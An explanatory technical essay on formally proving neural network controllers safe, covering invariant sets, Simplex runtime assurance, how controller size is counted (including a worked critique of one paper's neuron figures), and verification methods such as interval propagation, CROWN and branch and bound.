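# Formal safety assurance for neural controllers with millions of neurons

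## What is a neural controller, and what does it mean to prove it safe?

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network trained to map the observed state of a physical system to a command, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. Engineers have built them for driving, aerospace guidance and nuclear fusion, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over many runs to increase a numerical reward. A policy with a high average reward can still put the system in a dangerous state. Formal safety assurance is the attempt to prove mathematically that this cannot happen.

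Large neural controllers are difficult to prove safe. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) write that policies in earlier work typically had no more than 400 neurons, the small computing units of a network, while their own have between 0.4 million and 7 million. A proof that works for a network of 400 neurons may not be possible for one of several million, depending largely on what the proof is meant to establish.

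### The control loop

A digital controller works in a loop. At each tick of a clock the sensors supply the current state s, the policy computes a command c from it, and the physics of the system then carries it to its next state:

next state = s + f(s, c) × Δt

Here f is the dynamics, the rule that gives the state's rate of change under a given command, and Δt is the time step. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses a time step of 0.01 seconds in its experiments. The formula (Euler's method) treats the rate of change as constant during each step. This is an approximation, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it can be poor when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. So even before a neural network is involved, a proof is about a model of the machine.

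A safety specification adds two sets of states to this loop: the initial states, where the system may start, and the safe set, where it is allowed to be. Every state outside the safe set counts as unsafe.

The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that balances on its pivot. Its state consists of the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. It may start anywhere within 20 degrees of upright, moving at up to 20 degrees per second in either direction. The angle must then stay within 30 degrees and the velocity within 30 degrees per second. Zhu and colleagues began with a limit of 90 on each and tightened it to 30 to suit devices like the Segway, which balances its rider in a similar way and must not swing far.

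If the pendulum leans 10 degrees and is falling at 5 degrees per second, it leans 10.05 degrees one step later. In the textbook pendulum, the command acts on the velocity and changes the angle only through the velocity, so a bad command now may lead to an unsafe angle many steps later.

### From state to command

The policy is simple arithmetic, repeated many times. In the networks that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the results through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

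Take a made-up policy for the pendulum with two neurons in its single hidden layer. The pendulum leans 10 degrees and is already swinging back at 5 degrees per second, so η = 10 and ω = −5. Then:

h₁ = max(0, η + 0.5ω − 2) = max(0, 10 − 2.5 − 2) = 5.5

h₂ = max(0, −η − 0.5ω − 2) = max(0, −10 + 2.5 − 2) = 0

c = −2h₁ + 2h₂ = −11

The negative command pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the pendulum leaned the other way, h₂ would be active and h₁ would be zero. Near upright, both are zero and so is the command. In each of these three cases the command is a linear formula in η and ω, so the network consists of three linear pieces joined together. The pendulum policy in Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks has hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, and the number of possible pieces grows so fast with the number of neurons that verification algorithms cannot simply list them.

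### Why simulation is not proof

The obvious way to check whether a policy is safe is to run it, and a failure shows that it isn't. Zhu and colleagues simulated a trained pendulum policy 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps (50 seconds) each, and it entered an unsafe state 41 times. But on seven of their fifteen benchmark systems, the network had no failures in 1,000 runs, and it is much less clear what that shows about safety.

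Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this situation called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is larger than about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. To derive this, suppose each run fails with probability p, so that n clean runs in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

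So 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If each run lasts 50 seconds, that could mean one failure in roughly four and a half hours of operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a threshold for commercial aviation of about one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

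Even this assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Failures tend to occur in corners of the state space that random sampling seldom reaches. When Shi and colleagues checked a first candidate for a simple pendulum controller, the state that showed it to be inadequate was an actual corner, with an angle of 20 degrees and a speed of 20 degrees per second. More runs help, but they can't cover every possible state because the set is practically infinite.

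### Three things one might prove

The weakest claim is about the network alone: whenever its input lies in a given set, its output lies in another given set. For the toy policy above, take all angles from 5 to 20 degrees and all velocities from −5 to 5 degrees per second. Then η + 0.5ω − 2 lies between 0.5 and 20.5, h₂ is zero throughout, and the command must lie between −41 and −1. This proves, for infinitely many states, that the policy pushes in the right direction. Whether it pushes hard enough depends on the pendulum, which the proof doesn't model. Liu and colleagues, whose survey covers claims of this kind, explicitly exclude closed-loop safety from its scope.

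Safety for a limited time depends on the physical system as well as the network. It means that from every initial state, the loop avoids all unsafe states for a fixed number of steps. The usual test, given in Johnson's slides on verifying autonomous systems, is to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach and check that it includes no unsafe states. Sometimes a time-limited guarantee is the only sensible one to ask for. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in a system with randomness, an event with a tiny probability at each step will eventually happen with probability one. They suggest the length of the mission or the expected battery life as a natural limit.

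The strongest claim is that the loop never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. Zhu and colleagues try to prove this, partly because reinforcement learning considers only runs of finite length. They found the leading network verifiers of the time ineffective at proving it when the dynamics were complex.

A verification program returns one of three results: the property holds, the property fails, or unknown. Liu and colleagues call a program sound if the property really does hold whenever the result is "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Fast methods are usually incomplete. They compute a range of outputs somewhat wider than the true one, so when that range overlaps a forbidden region, they cannot tell whether the network can actually produce a forbidden output. Safety assurance can tolerate incompleteness but not unsoundness.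 Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A simulation that searches for failures and reports "safe" when it finds none is complete but unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) makes this point about heuristic searches in general.

Verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on a particular machine, and every verifier they tested missed the problem. They sabotaged these networks deliberately, and the discrepancy is probably tiny in an honestly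 trained controller. Still, a proof that holds with no margin to spare may not hold for the running code.

### Invariant sets

A proof that the system is safe for all time needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Checking the system one step at a time would never finish.

A system with one variable can show the idea. Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% per step without control, and the controller adds a command c between −2 and 2. The next value is then 1.1x + c. The safe set is the interval from −30 to 30. A simple controller uses c = −0.3x, cut off at the limits. If x = 20, the next value is 22 − 2 = 20, so the deviation stays the same. From any x between −20 and 20, the next value is also between −20 and 20, so this interval is invariant.

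Now start at x = 25, comfortably inside the safe set. The controller pushes as hard as it can, and x still moves to 25.5, then to 26.05, and on the eighth step it passes 30. A proof of safety for seven steps from this state would be perfectly correct. It would also be of little comfort. Hobbs and colleagues have a more vivid case, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not hit anything yet, but no command can save it. (They call the allowed states the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for an invariant part of it; Shi and colleagues use "safe" for the allowed states.)

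Zhu and colleagues list the three conditions that an invariant set must meet to prove safety: it contains no unsafe state, it contains all the initial states, and every state in it leads to another state in it. If the one-variable system starts between −10 and 10, the interval from −20 to 20 meets all three conditions, so three finite checks prove the system safe for infinitely many steps. The proof applies to the system and the controller together. The same interval might not be invariant with a weaker controller, so a proof about one controller does not transfer to another.

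### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

For a large network, the last of those conditions is the difficult one to prove, because it involves the network's command at every state in the set. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by letting an unproved policy run and adding a component that checks each command and overrides some of them.

The classic form is the Simplex design of the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose motto is "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one with a correctness proof and a fast one without. The system runs the fast program with a guard that stops it from altering the items, then checks that the output is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or time runs out, the system falls back on the slow program. The combination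 always sorts correctly, whatever is inside the fast program. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Inspecting a command may not show whether it is correct, so the check is applied to the state the command would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a formula for switching between the policy and a backup controller. The system predicts the next state under the policy's command. If that state lies in the backup controller's invariant set, the system sends the policy's command unchanged; otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

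In the one-variable system, if x = 19 and the policy outputs c = 0, the predicted next state is 20.9. This is outside the interval, so the backup takes over with c = −2 and x moves to 18.9. If the policy had output −1, the prediction would have been 19.9 and the backup would not have taken over. Either way, the next state is inside the interval, and the same reasoning, which doesn't depend on the policy's weights, applies again at the next step.

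The backup can be simple. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe a ground rover whose backup only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the backup can guarantee safety as long as it takes over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently, which keeps the rover safe but stationary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a rule for returning control to the neural controller.

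The untrusted controller can also be a human. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues present this as runtime assurance with a human as the primary controller.

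They also state that verifying safety does not get harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that the work does not have to be repeated when that controller changes. This is the property that matters most for large networks. However, the guarantee lapses if the real system departs significantly from the model that predicts the next state, and it covers only the requirements in the specification. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for cars mostly check for collisions and road boundaries, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Someone also has to find an invariant set for the backup that is large enough to give the policy room to work. The pendulum has only two state variables, regardless of how many neurons its policy has, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that the methods for computing such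 sets explicitly do not generally scale to complex systems with many state variables.

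## How large are these controllers, and in what unit is size counted?

The two common units of neural network size are the neuron and the parameter, which is a single trained weight or bias. The toy pendulum policy with two neurons has nine parameters, because each neuron has two weights and a bias, and so does the output. The output's bias is zero, but it still counts. Real controllers have far more parameters per neuron, often a hundred or more, so a network with a million neurons is much larger than one with a million parameters.

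### Counting neurons and parameters

In a dense layer, every neuron receives every value from the previous layer. If m values feed a layer of n neurons, each neuron has m weights and one bias, so the layer has n × (m + 1) parameters.

Take a controller with two inputs, hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, and one output:

first hidden layer: 240 × (2 + 1) = 720

second hidden layer: 200 × (240 + 1) = 48,200

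output: 1 × (200 + 1) = 201

total: 49,121 parameters

The same network has 440 neurons if we count only the hidden layers, as Zhu and colleagues do. About 98% of its parameters lie between the two hidden layers, both of which are wide.

A larger controller has seven inputs, hidden layers of 500, 400 and 300 neurons, and four outputs:

first hidden layer: 500 × (7 + 1) = 4,000

second hidden layer: 400 × (500 + 1) = 200,400

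third hidden layer: 300 × (400 + 1) = 120,300

output: 4 × (300 + 1) = 1,204

total: 325,904 parameters

The second network has 1,200 neurons, 2.7 times as many as the first, but 6.6 times as many parameters. In general, k hidden layers of width w contain kw neurons and roughly (k − 1)w² parameters, as long as there are few inputs and outputs. Doubling the width therefore doubles the neurons and roughly quadruples the parameters. This means no fixed factor converts neurons to parameters. The first network has about 112 parameters per neuron and the second about 272.

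Convolutional networks, which process images, can have more neurons than parameters because they apply the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. A single 3 × 3 filter has ten parameters (nine weights and a bias), but if it produces a value at each point of a 100 × 100 image, it accounts for 10,000 neurons. The controllers that matter here are dense, however, so the arithmetic above applies to them.

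Parameter count is the more useful unit for estimating how much memory a network needs. At four bytes per parameter, the usual single precision, the larger network takes up about 1.3 megabytes. Neuron count matters more for an exact proof, because each ReLU neuron can be either active or zero. With 440 of them there are 2⁴⁴⁰ combinations, a 133-digit number, although most can never occur. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a verification tool whose exact method follows a set of inputs through the network layer by layer, and each ReLU neuron can split that set in two.

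### Four hundred neurons or seven million?

In their paper on Aegis, a method for building shields, Shi and colleagues contrast their own policies, which have 0.4 to 7 million neurons, with earlier ones, which have at most 400. For the earlier policies they cite the NNV tool and FalsifAI, a method that searches neural controllers for failures. Taken at face value, this is an increase by a factor of up to 17,500.

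But this conflicts with their statement that they used the same network architecture as Zhu and colleagues for each system, with two or three fully connected layers. The architectures that Zhu and colleagues list run from 240 × 200 to 500 × 400 × 300, or 440 to 1,200 neurons.

The reported figures don't match parameter counts either. The largest of these architectures has about a third of a million parameters, fewer than the smallest size that Shi and colleagues report.

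The conflict is clearer in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), which shares several authors with the Aegis paper. It takes its controllers from the official implementation of Zhu and colleagues, lists the width of each hidden layer, and states in the text that the controllers have 440 to 1,200 neurons. It makes the same comparison as the Aegis paper, with the same two citations, to earlier controllers of no more than 400, so its upper limit is only three times the earlier one.

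Five of the systems appear in both papers. The parameter counts below follow from the listed layers, inputs and outputs.

| System | Hidden layers in the companion paper | Neurons | Parameters | "Neurons" in the Aegis paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 240, 200 | 440 | 49,121 | 0.4 million |
| Pendulum | 280, 240, 200 | 720 | 116,681 | 7 million |
| Self-driving car | 300, 250, 200 | 750 | 126,551 | 0.7 million |
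| Cart and pole | 300, 250, 200 | 750 | 127,151 | 0.7 million and 7 million (two versions) |
| Four-car platoon | 500, 400, 300 | 1,200 | 325,904 | 7 million |

No single conversion factor turns one column into another. For the quadcopter, the reported number is about 900 times the number of neurons, and for the pendulum it is nearly 10,000 times. Measured against parameters, the factor is about 8 for the quadcopter and 60 for the pendulum. (The pendulum has a smaller discrepancy of its own, since Zhu and colleagues list only two hidden layers for it, of 240 and 200 neurons. Either version has well under a thousand neurons.)

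A dense network of seven million neurons, spread evenly over three hidden layers, would have about 2.33 million neurons per layer. Each of the two connections between hidden layers would need 2.33 million squared weights, or about 5.4 trillion, for a total of about 11 trillion. At four bytes each, these weights would take up about 44 terabytes, almost 90 times the 504 gigabytes of memory on the server Shi and colleagues used for their experiments. Even the quadcopter's 0.4 million neurons, if densely connected and split equally between two layers, would need 40 billion weights, or 160 gigabytes.

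The weights would fit easily on the server if nearly all seven million neurons were in the first layer and the other two layers had a few hundred each. But Zhu and colleagues list no such architecture, so the two statements would still conflict.

The reported figure of seven million neurons conflicts with the reported architecture, and the conflict will remain unresolved until someone checks the trained networks. In the instructions for their published code, Shi and colleagues direct users to the repository of Zhu and colleagues for the policy files. Those files contain the weights, which show the width of every layer.

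The safety argument for a shield does not depend on the policy's size, but the evidence on scaling does. Shi and colleagues compare how long it takes to build a shield for small, medium and large policies, which they list at 0.4, 0.7 and 7 million neurons. If the true range is 440 to 1,200 neurons, the largest policy is less than three times the size of the smallest.

### From a hundred neurons to billions of parameters

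The figure of 400 neurons for earlier work is easier to support. Tran and colleagues test NNV on an adaptive cruise controller, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. They also test NNV on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of these networks has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

In the same paper, Tran and colleagues report that NNV can also analyse VGG16 and VGG19, larger networks with more than 100 million parameters each. These are image-recognition networks, not controllers, and NNV checks them for robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. A robustness proof covers only small changes to one image, whereas a safety proof for a controller has to cover every state the system might be in. Success with VGG16 therefore does not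 show that NNV could verify the safety of a controller of the same size.

The policies that now run on robots are larger still. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, often build on pretrained models with billions of parameters. The 2026 project *AEGIS: A Backup Reflex for Physical AI* uses a robot manipulation policy with 4.14 billion parameters, about 12,700 times as many as the four-car platoon controller. This project is unrelated to the shields of Shi and colleagues.

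The project also reverses the Simplex design by using a stronger policy as the backup instead of a simple verified one. A probe of about ten kilobytes reads the active policy's internal activations, and when it detects signs of trouble, the system switches to the 4.14-billion-parameter policy for the steps that need it. This switch provides an early warning but no proof of safety.

| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | Parameters |
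|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller tested with NNV | 5 layers of 20 | 100 | about 1,800 |
| ACAS Xu, each of 45 networks | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | about 13,000 |
| Architectures of Zhu and colleagues | from 240 × 200 to 500 × 400 × 300 | 440 to 1,200 | about 49,000 to 330,000 |
| VGG16 and VGG19 (image recognition, not control) | convolutional and dense | rarely stated | over 100 million |
| Robot manipulation policy in *AEGIS* | not listed | rarely stated | 4.14 billion |

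The last two rows give only parameter counts because engineers normally describe large models that way. It is also less clear what counts as a neuron in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention layers multiply values computed from the input by one another, as well as by fixed weights, and there is no obvious way to count these operations as neurons.

The seven-million figure is also strange compared with these numbers. A dense network with 11 trillion weights for balancing a pendulum would be more than 2,600 times as large as the robot manipulation policy.

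The controllers in this verification work have tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters, while the policies on current robots have several billion. That is the size gap between them, not 400 neurons versus seven million.

### Depth, inputs and state variables

Neither unit reliably predicts how hard a controller is to analyse. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* provides some evidence of this by testing controllers with two tools that search for unsafe runs. PSY-TaLiRo is an established tool, while Synthify speeds up the search by replacing the network with a simple program, then checks any failure it finds against the real network. PSY-TaLiRo found a violation in 99.8% of its trials with the 750-neuron cart-and-pole controller. It found none with a smaller, 440-neuron lane-keeping controller, although Synthify found one in every trial.

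A neuron count leaves out depth, the number of layers, among other things. The ACAS Xu networks have fewer neurons than the quadcopter controller but three times as many hidden layers. Depth matters for fast verification methods, which compute a range of possible values after each layer and feed it into the next. If, hypothetically, each layer made the range 10% wider than it should be, the range would be 21% too wide after two layers and 77% too wide after six. After 30 layers, it would be more than 17 times as wide as it should be and probably useless.

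The number of inputs can matter even more. The companion paper lists the same hidden layers, of 280, 240 and 200 neurons, for the pendulum and for an oscillator with a filter attached. The pendulum policy has two inputs and one output, and the oscillator policy has 18 inputs and two outputs. The oscillator policy has the same number of neurons and only 4% more parameters (121,362, compared with 116,681). Suppose a verifier divides the range of each input into ten parts and checks every combination. The pendulum needs 100 checks. The oscillator needs 10¹⁸, which would take more than 31,000 years at a million checks per second. Practical methods avoid dividing every input so finely, but the size of the input space still affects them. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV's developers state that they choose between exact and approximate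 analysis according to the complexity of the problem, including the size of both the network and its input.

A policy's inputs can differ from the state variables of the system it controls. In small benchmarks they are mostly the same, because the policy receives the angles, speeds and distances directly. But a policy that drives a car using a camera might take in a 224 × 224 colour image, which contains 150,528 numbers, whereas a simple model of the car might need only its position, heading and speed. A proof about the network has to account for the image, while a shield can use the car's state instead if something else measures that state reliably.

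The number of state variables is therefore the more important measure for a shield. The systems of Zhu and colleagues have between 2 and 18. A robot with 30 joints has 60 for its joint angles and speeds alone, and more for the position of its body and the objects it is handling.

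## Why does a proof about the network itself get harder as the network grows?

Network verification treats the policy as a function f. For a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the aim is to prove that:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For the toy pendulum policy, X was a range of angles and velocities, and Y contained the negative commands. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is not in Y. The property holds if none exists.

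Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but proving that none exists can take far longer. The network's width, depth and number of inputs affect the proof time in very different ways.

### Each undecided neuron doubles the cases

If we knew which ReLU neurons were active and which were inactive (outputting zero), the whole network would be a single linear formula. Linear programming, a fast standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, would then find its largest output. But some neurons are undecided, meaning they are active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. Each undecided neuron doubles the number of linear programs to solve, so n undecided neurons require 2ⁿ.

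There is probably no method that stays fast on every network as networks grow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU neuron can then evaluate a clause:

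y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three terms is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the maximum is 0 and y = 1. If all three are false, y = 0. The network adds up the values of y for all the clauses, and with m clauses the total reaches m only if every clause is true. A program that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. (Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add neurons that force each one close to 0 or 1.)

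NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex that splits a neuron into its two cases only after other ways of settling it have failed. On the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

Even so, the proofs were slow. One property limited the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours and more than 1.5 million splits in total, and the program timed out on the other four.

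Verifiers have become much better since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* covers an annual contest that includes the same ten ACAS Xu properties, split into 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs solved all 186.

### Counting regions instead of cases

Most of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur. If a policy has two inputs, for example, each possible input is a point in a plane. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides this plane along a straight line and is active on one side and inactive on the other. A combination can occur only if some region of the plane is on the required side of every line.

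The number of regions is easy to bound. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k regions. With n inputs instead of two, the lines become hyperplanes, and N of them create at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. For 440 neurons and two inputs, this gives 1 + 440 + 96,580 = 97,021. The network is linear within each region, so 97,021 regions require about as many linear programs. That is a manageable number, unlike 2⁴⁴⁰.

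*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this argument to prove that, with the number of inputs fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the number of neurons in networks with a single hidden layer. It proves the same for two-level lattice networks, which take minimums and maximums of linear functions.

This is consistent with the result of Katz and colleagues, because their construction needs one input for every variable in the puzzle, and the region count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 440 neurons and 18 inputs, as many as the oscillator policy has, the formula gives about 4 × 10³¹ regions. Once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives no reduction from the full 2ᴺ. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that verification is already hard in the worst case for two-layer networks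 with no limit on the number of inputs and outputs.

The figure of 97,021 also assumes that all 440 neurons are in one hidden layer. The network that Zhu and colleagues used has 240 in the first layer and 200 in the second. With two inputs, the first layer creates up to 28,921 regions. The second layer adds 200 new lines inside each region, which can divide it into 20,101 pieces. That makes up to about 581 million regions, 6,000 times as many for the same number of neurons. At a thousand linear programs per second, working through them would take almost a week.

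In general, a network with k hidden layers of width w and d inputs has at most on the order of w^(k × d) regions. With the other quantities fixed, this bound grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth or the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that a program can decide any property of this kind by listing the regions, in time roughly proportional to that bound, and that essentially no method can do better in the worst case, assuming the widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a single input.

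So a wide, shallow policy with two inputs can be far easier to verify than a narrow, deep one. An extreme example from the 2026 competition was a set of 32 two-level lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Five programs solved every problem in the set, though many of the parameters are zero. According to *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, some deep networks would need exponentially more neurons in lattice form, so converting an ordinary policy into a lattice may produce a network whose size makes it hard to verify.

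### Interval propagation

Since listing every region is rarely practical, most verifiers first calculate bounds on the output and consider separate cases only if the bounds are not good enough. The simplest bounds come from interval propagation. Given a range for each input, the lowest possible weighted sum uses the bottom of the range wherever the weight is positive and the top wherever it is negative. The highest sum does the opposite. For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, inputs between l and u give weighted sums between l′ and u′:

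l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The ReLU then replaces negative endpoints with zero, and the resulting range becomes the next layer's input range. This takes little more computation than running the network.

Here is a made-up policy with one input x, the deviation from a target, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

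h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

c = h₁ − h₂

The command c is 0 when the deviation x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 2, and stays at 2 when x is larger. Suppose x can be anything from −2 to 8, and we want to prove that c never exceeds 3. This is true because c is always between 0 and 2.

Interval propagation can't prove this property. It gives h₁ a range from 0 to 8 and h₂ a range from 0 to 6, so it bounds the command, h₁ − h₂, between 0 − 6 = −6 and 8 − 0 = 8. A command of 8 is impossible, because h₁ is 8 only when x = 8 and h₂ is 0 only when x is 2 or less. Interval propagation can't rule it out because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

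This looseness can arise even without a ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

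### CROWN and α-CROWN

A method called CROWN reduces the looseness by bounding each neuron with linear formulas instead of plain numbers. Let v be the weighted sum of an undecided neuron, with v between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then:

λv ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower bound is a line through the origin that can have any slope λ from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.

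In the example, h₁ has a weighted sum between −2 and 8, so h₁ ≤ 0.8(x + 2). To bound c from above we also need a lower bound for h₂, because the policy subtracts it. With a slope of 1, this is h₂ ≥ x − 2. Therefore:

c ≤ 0.8(x + 2) − (x − 2) = 3.6 − 0.2x

The right-hand side is largest at x = −2, where it equals 4. The same calculation for the lower end, again with a slope of 1, gives −2. CROWN has narrowed the range from [−6, 8] to [−2, 4] because part of x cancels out when the formulas are combined, but the upper end is still above 3.

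The slope of 1 was an arbitrary choice. α-CROWN treats the slope of every undecided neuron as a variable and adjusts it step by step to improve the final bound, much as training adjusts weights. In the example, the best slope for the upper bound is 0.8:

c ≤ 0.8(x + 2) − 0.8(x − 2) = 3.2

Now x cancels out completely. The bound is valid but still not good enough, and changing the slope further only makes it worse.

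### Branch and bound

The remaining option is to split the problem. Branch and bound picks an undecided neuron and calculates new bounds separately for its active and inactive cases. If the property is still undecided in either case, the method splits that case again.

Splitting on h₁ proves that the command in the example never exceeds 3. If x is negative, both neurons are inactive and the command is exactly 0. If x is between 0 and 8, then h₁ is exactly x, and since h₂ ≥ x − 2, the command is at most x − (x − 2) = 2. The proof took two cases, although two undecided neurons can require up to four.

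In a large network, this saving determines whether a proof is possible at all. Splitting 40 neurons in every combination produces about 1.1 trillion cases, which would take 35 years at a millisecond per case. A graphics processor (GPU) that handled 4,096 cases at once would cut that to about three days, but another 12 neurons would bring it back to 35 years. Larger networks tend to have more undecided neurons, and looser bounds that leave more cases to split.

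α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines all these steps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that it uses extra adjustable variables to include the effect of each split in the bound calculation, so it does not need to solve a linear program for every case. A GPU can then process thousands of cases together. PyRAT, which came third, splits the input ranges when the network is small and splits neurons when it is larger.

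Results on ACAS Xu give some idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

### Memory

Bound calculations run fastest on a GPU, whose memory is limited. Besides the network's weights, CROWN has to store the coefficients of its linear formulas, and these can take up as much space as the weights. For a network with d layers of width h, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the number of values in memory at the peak as:

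(d + C) × h²

C is the number of coefficient tables that the program holds at once. According to the formula, doubling the width should quadruple the memory. The measurements agree with this, since widening a four-layer network from 4,096 to 8,192 raised peak memory from 3.8 to 14.8 gigabytes. The formula is less accurate for depth. Going from four layers to eight at a width of 4,096 should at most double the memory, but the measured peak rose from 3.8 to 16.7 gigabytes. According to the paper, the formula leaves out several kinds of overhead, including buffers that grow with the model, and is meant as an explanation, not a precise prediction.

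The largest network tested had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights take up about 4.3 gigabytes, and calculating bounds with CROWN on one GPU used 26.8 gigabytes of memory at peak.

To reduce this, they borrowed two techniques that engineers use to train very large models. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a part of every weight table and of the calculation. With two GPUs, each needed 13.5 gigabytes for the 262,144-neuron layer, almost exactly half. The drawback appears in deeper networks, because each GPU then lacks some of the information it needs for CROWN's bounds on the neurons in between. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval propagation for those neurons instead. They measured how far the resulting output bounds were from the ordinary ones in three image-recognition networks with layers of 256 neurons:

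| Network | Largest change in the output bounds |
|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | less than 0.0000001 |
| 256 × 4 | 5.64 |
| 256 × 6 | 792 |

The bounds remained sound throughout, but bounds that are off by hundreds are unlikely to prove anything.

Fully sharded storage avoids this problem. Each GPU permanently stores only a share of the weights. The GPUs assemble each layer's complete weight table just before the program reaches that layer and discard it straight afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so in the reported tests the bounds were identical to the last bit. On wide networks, sharding across two GPUs lowered peak memory use by 34 to 39%. The reduction was less than half because every GPU still holds all the coefficients and one complete layer.

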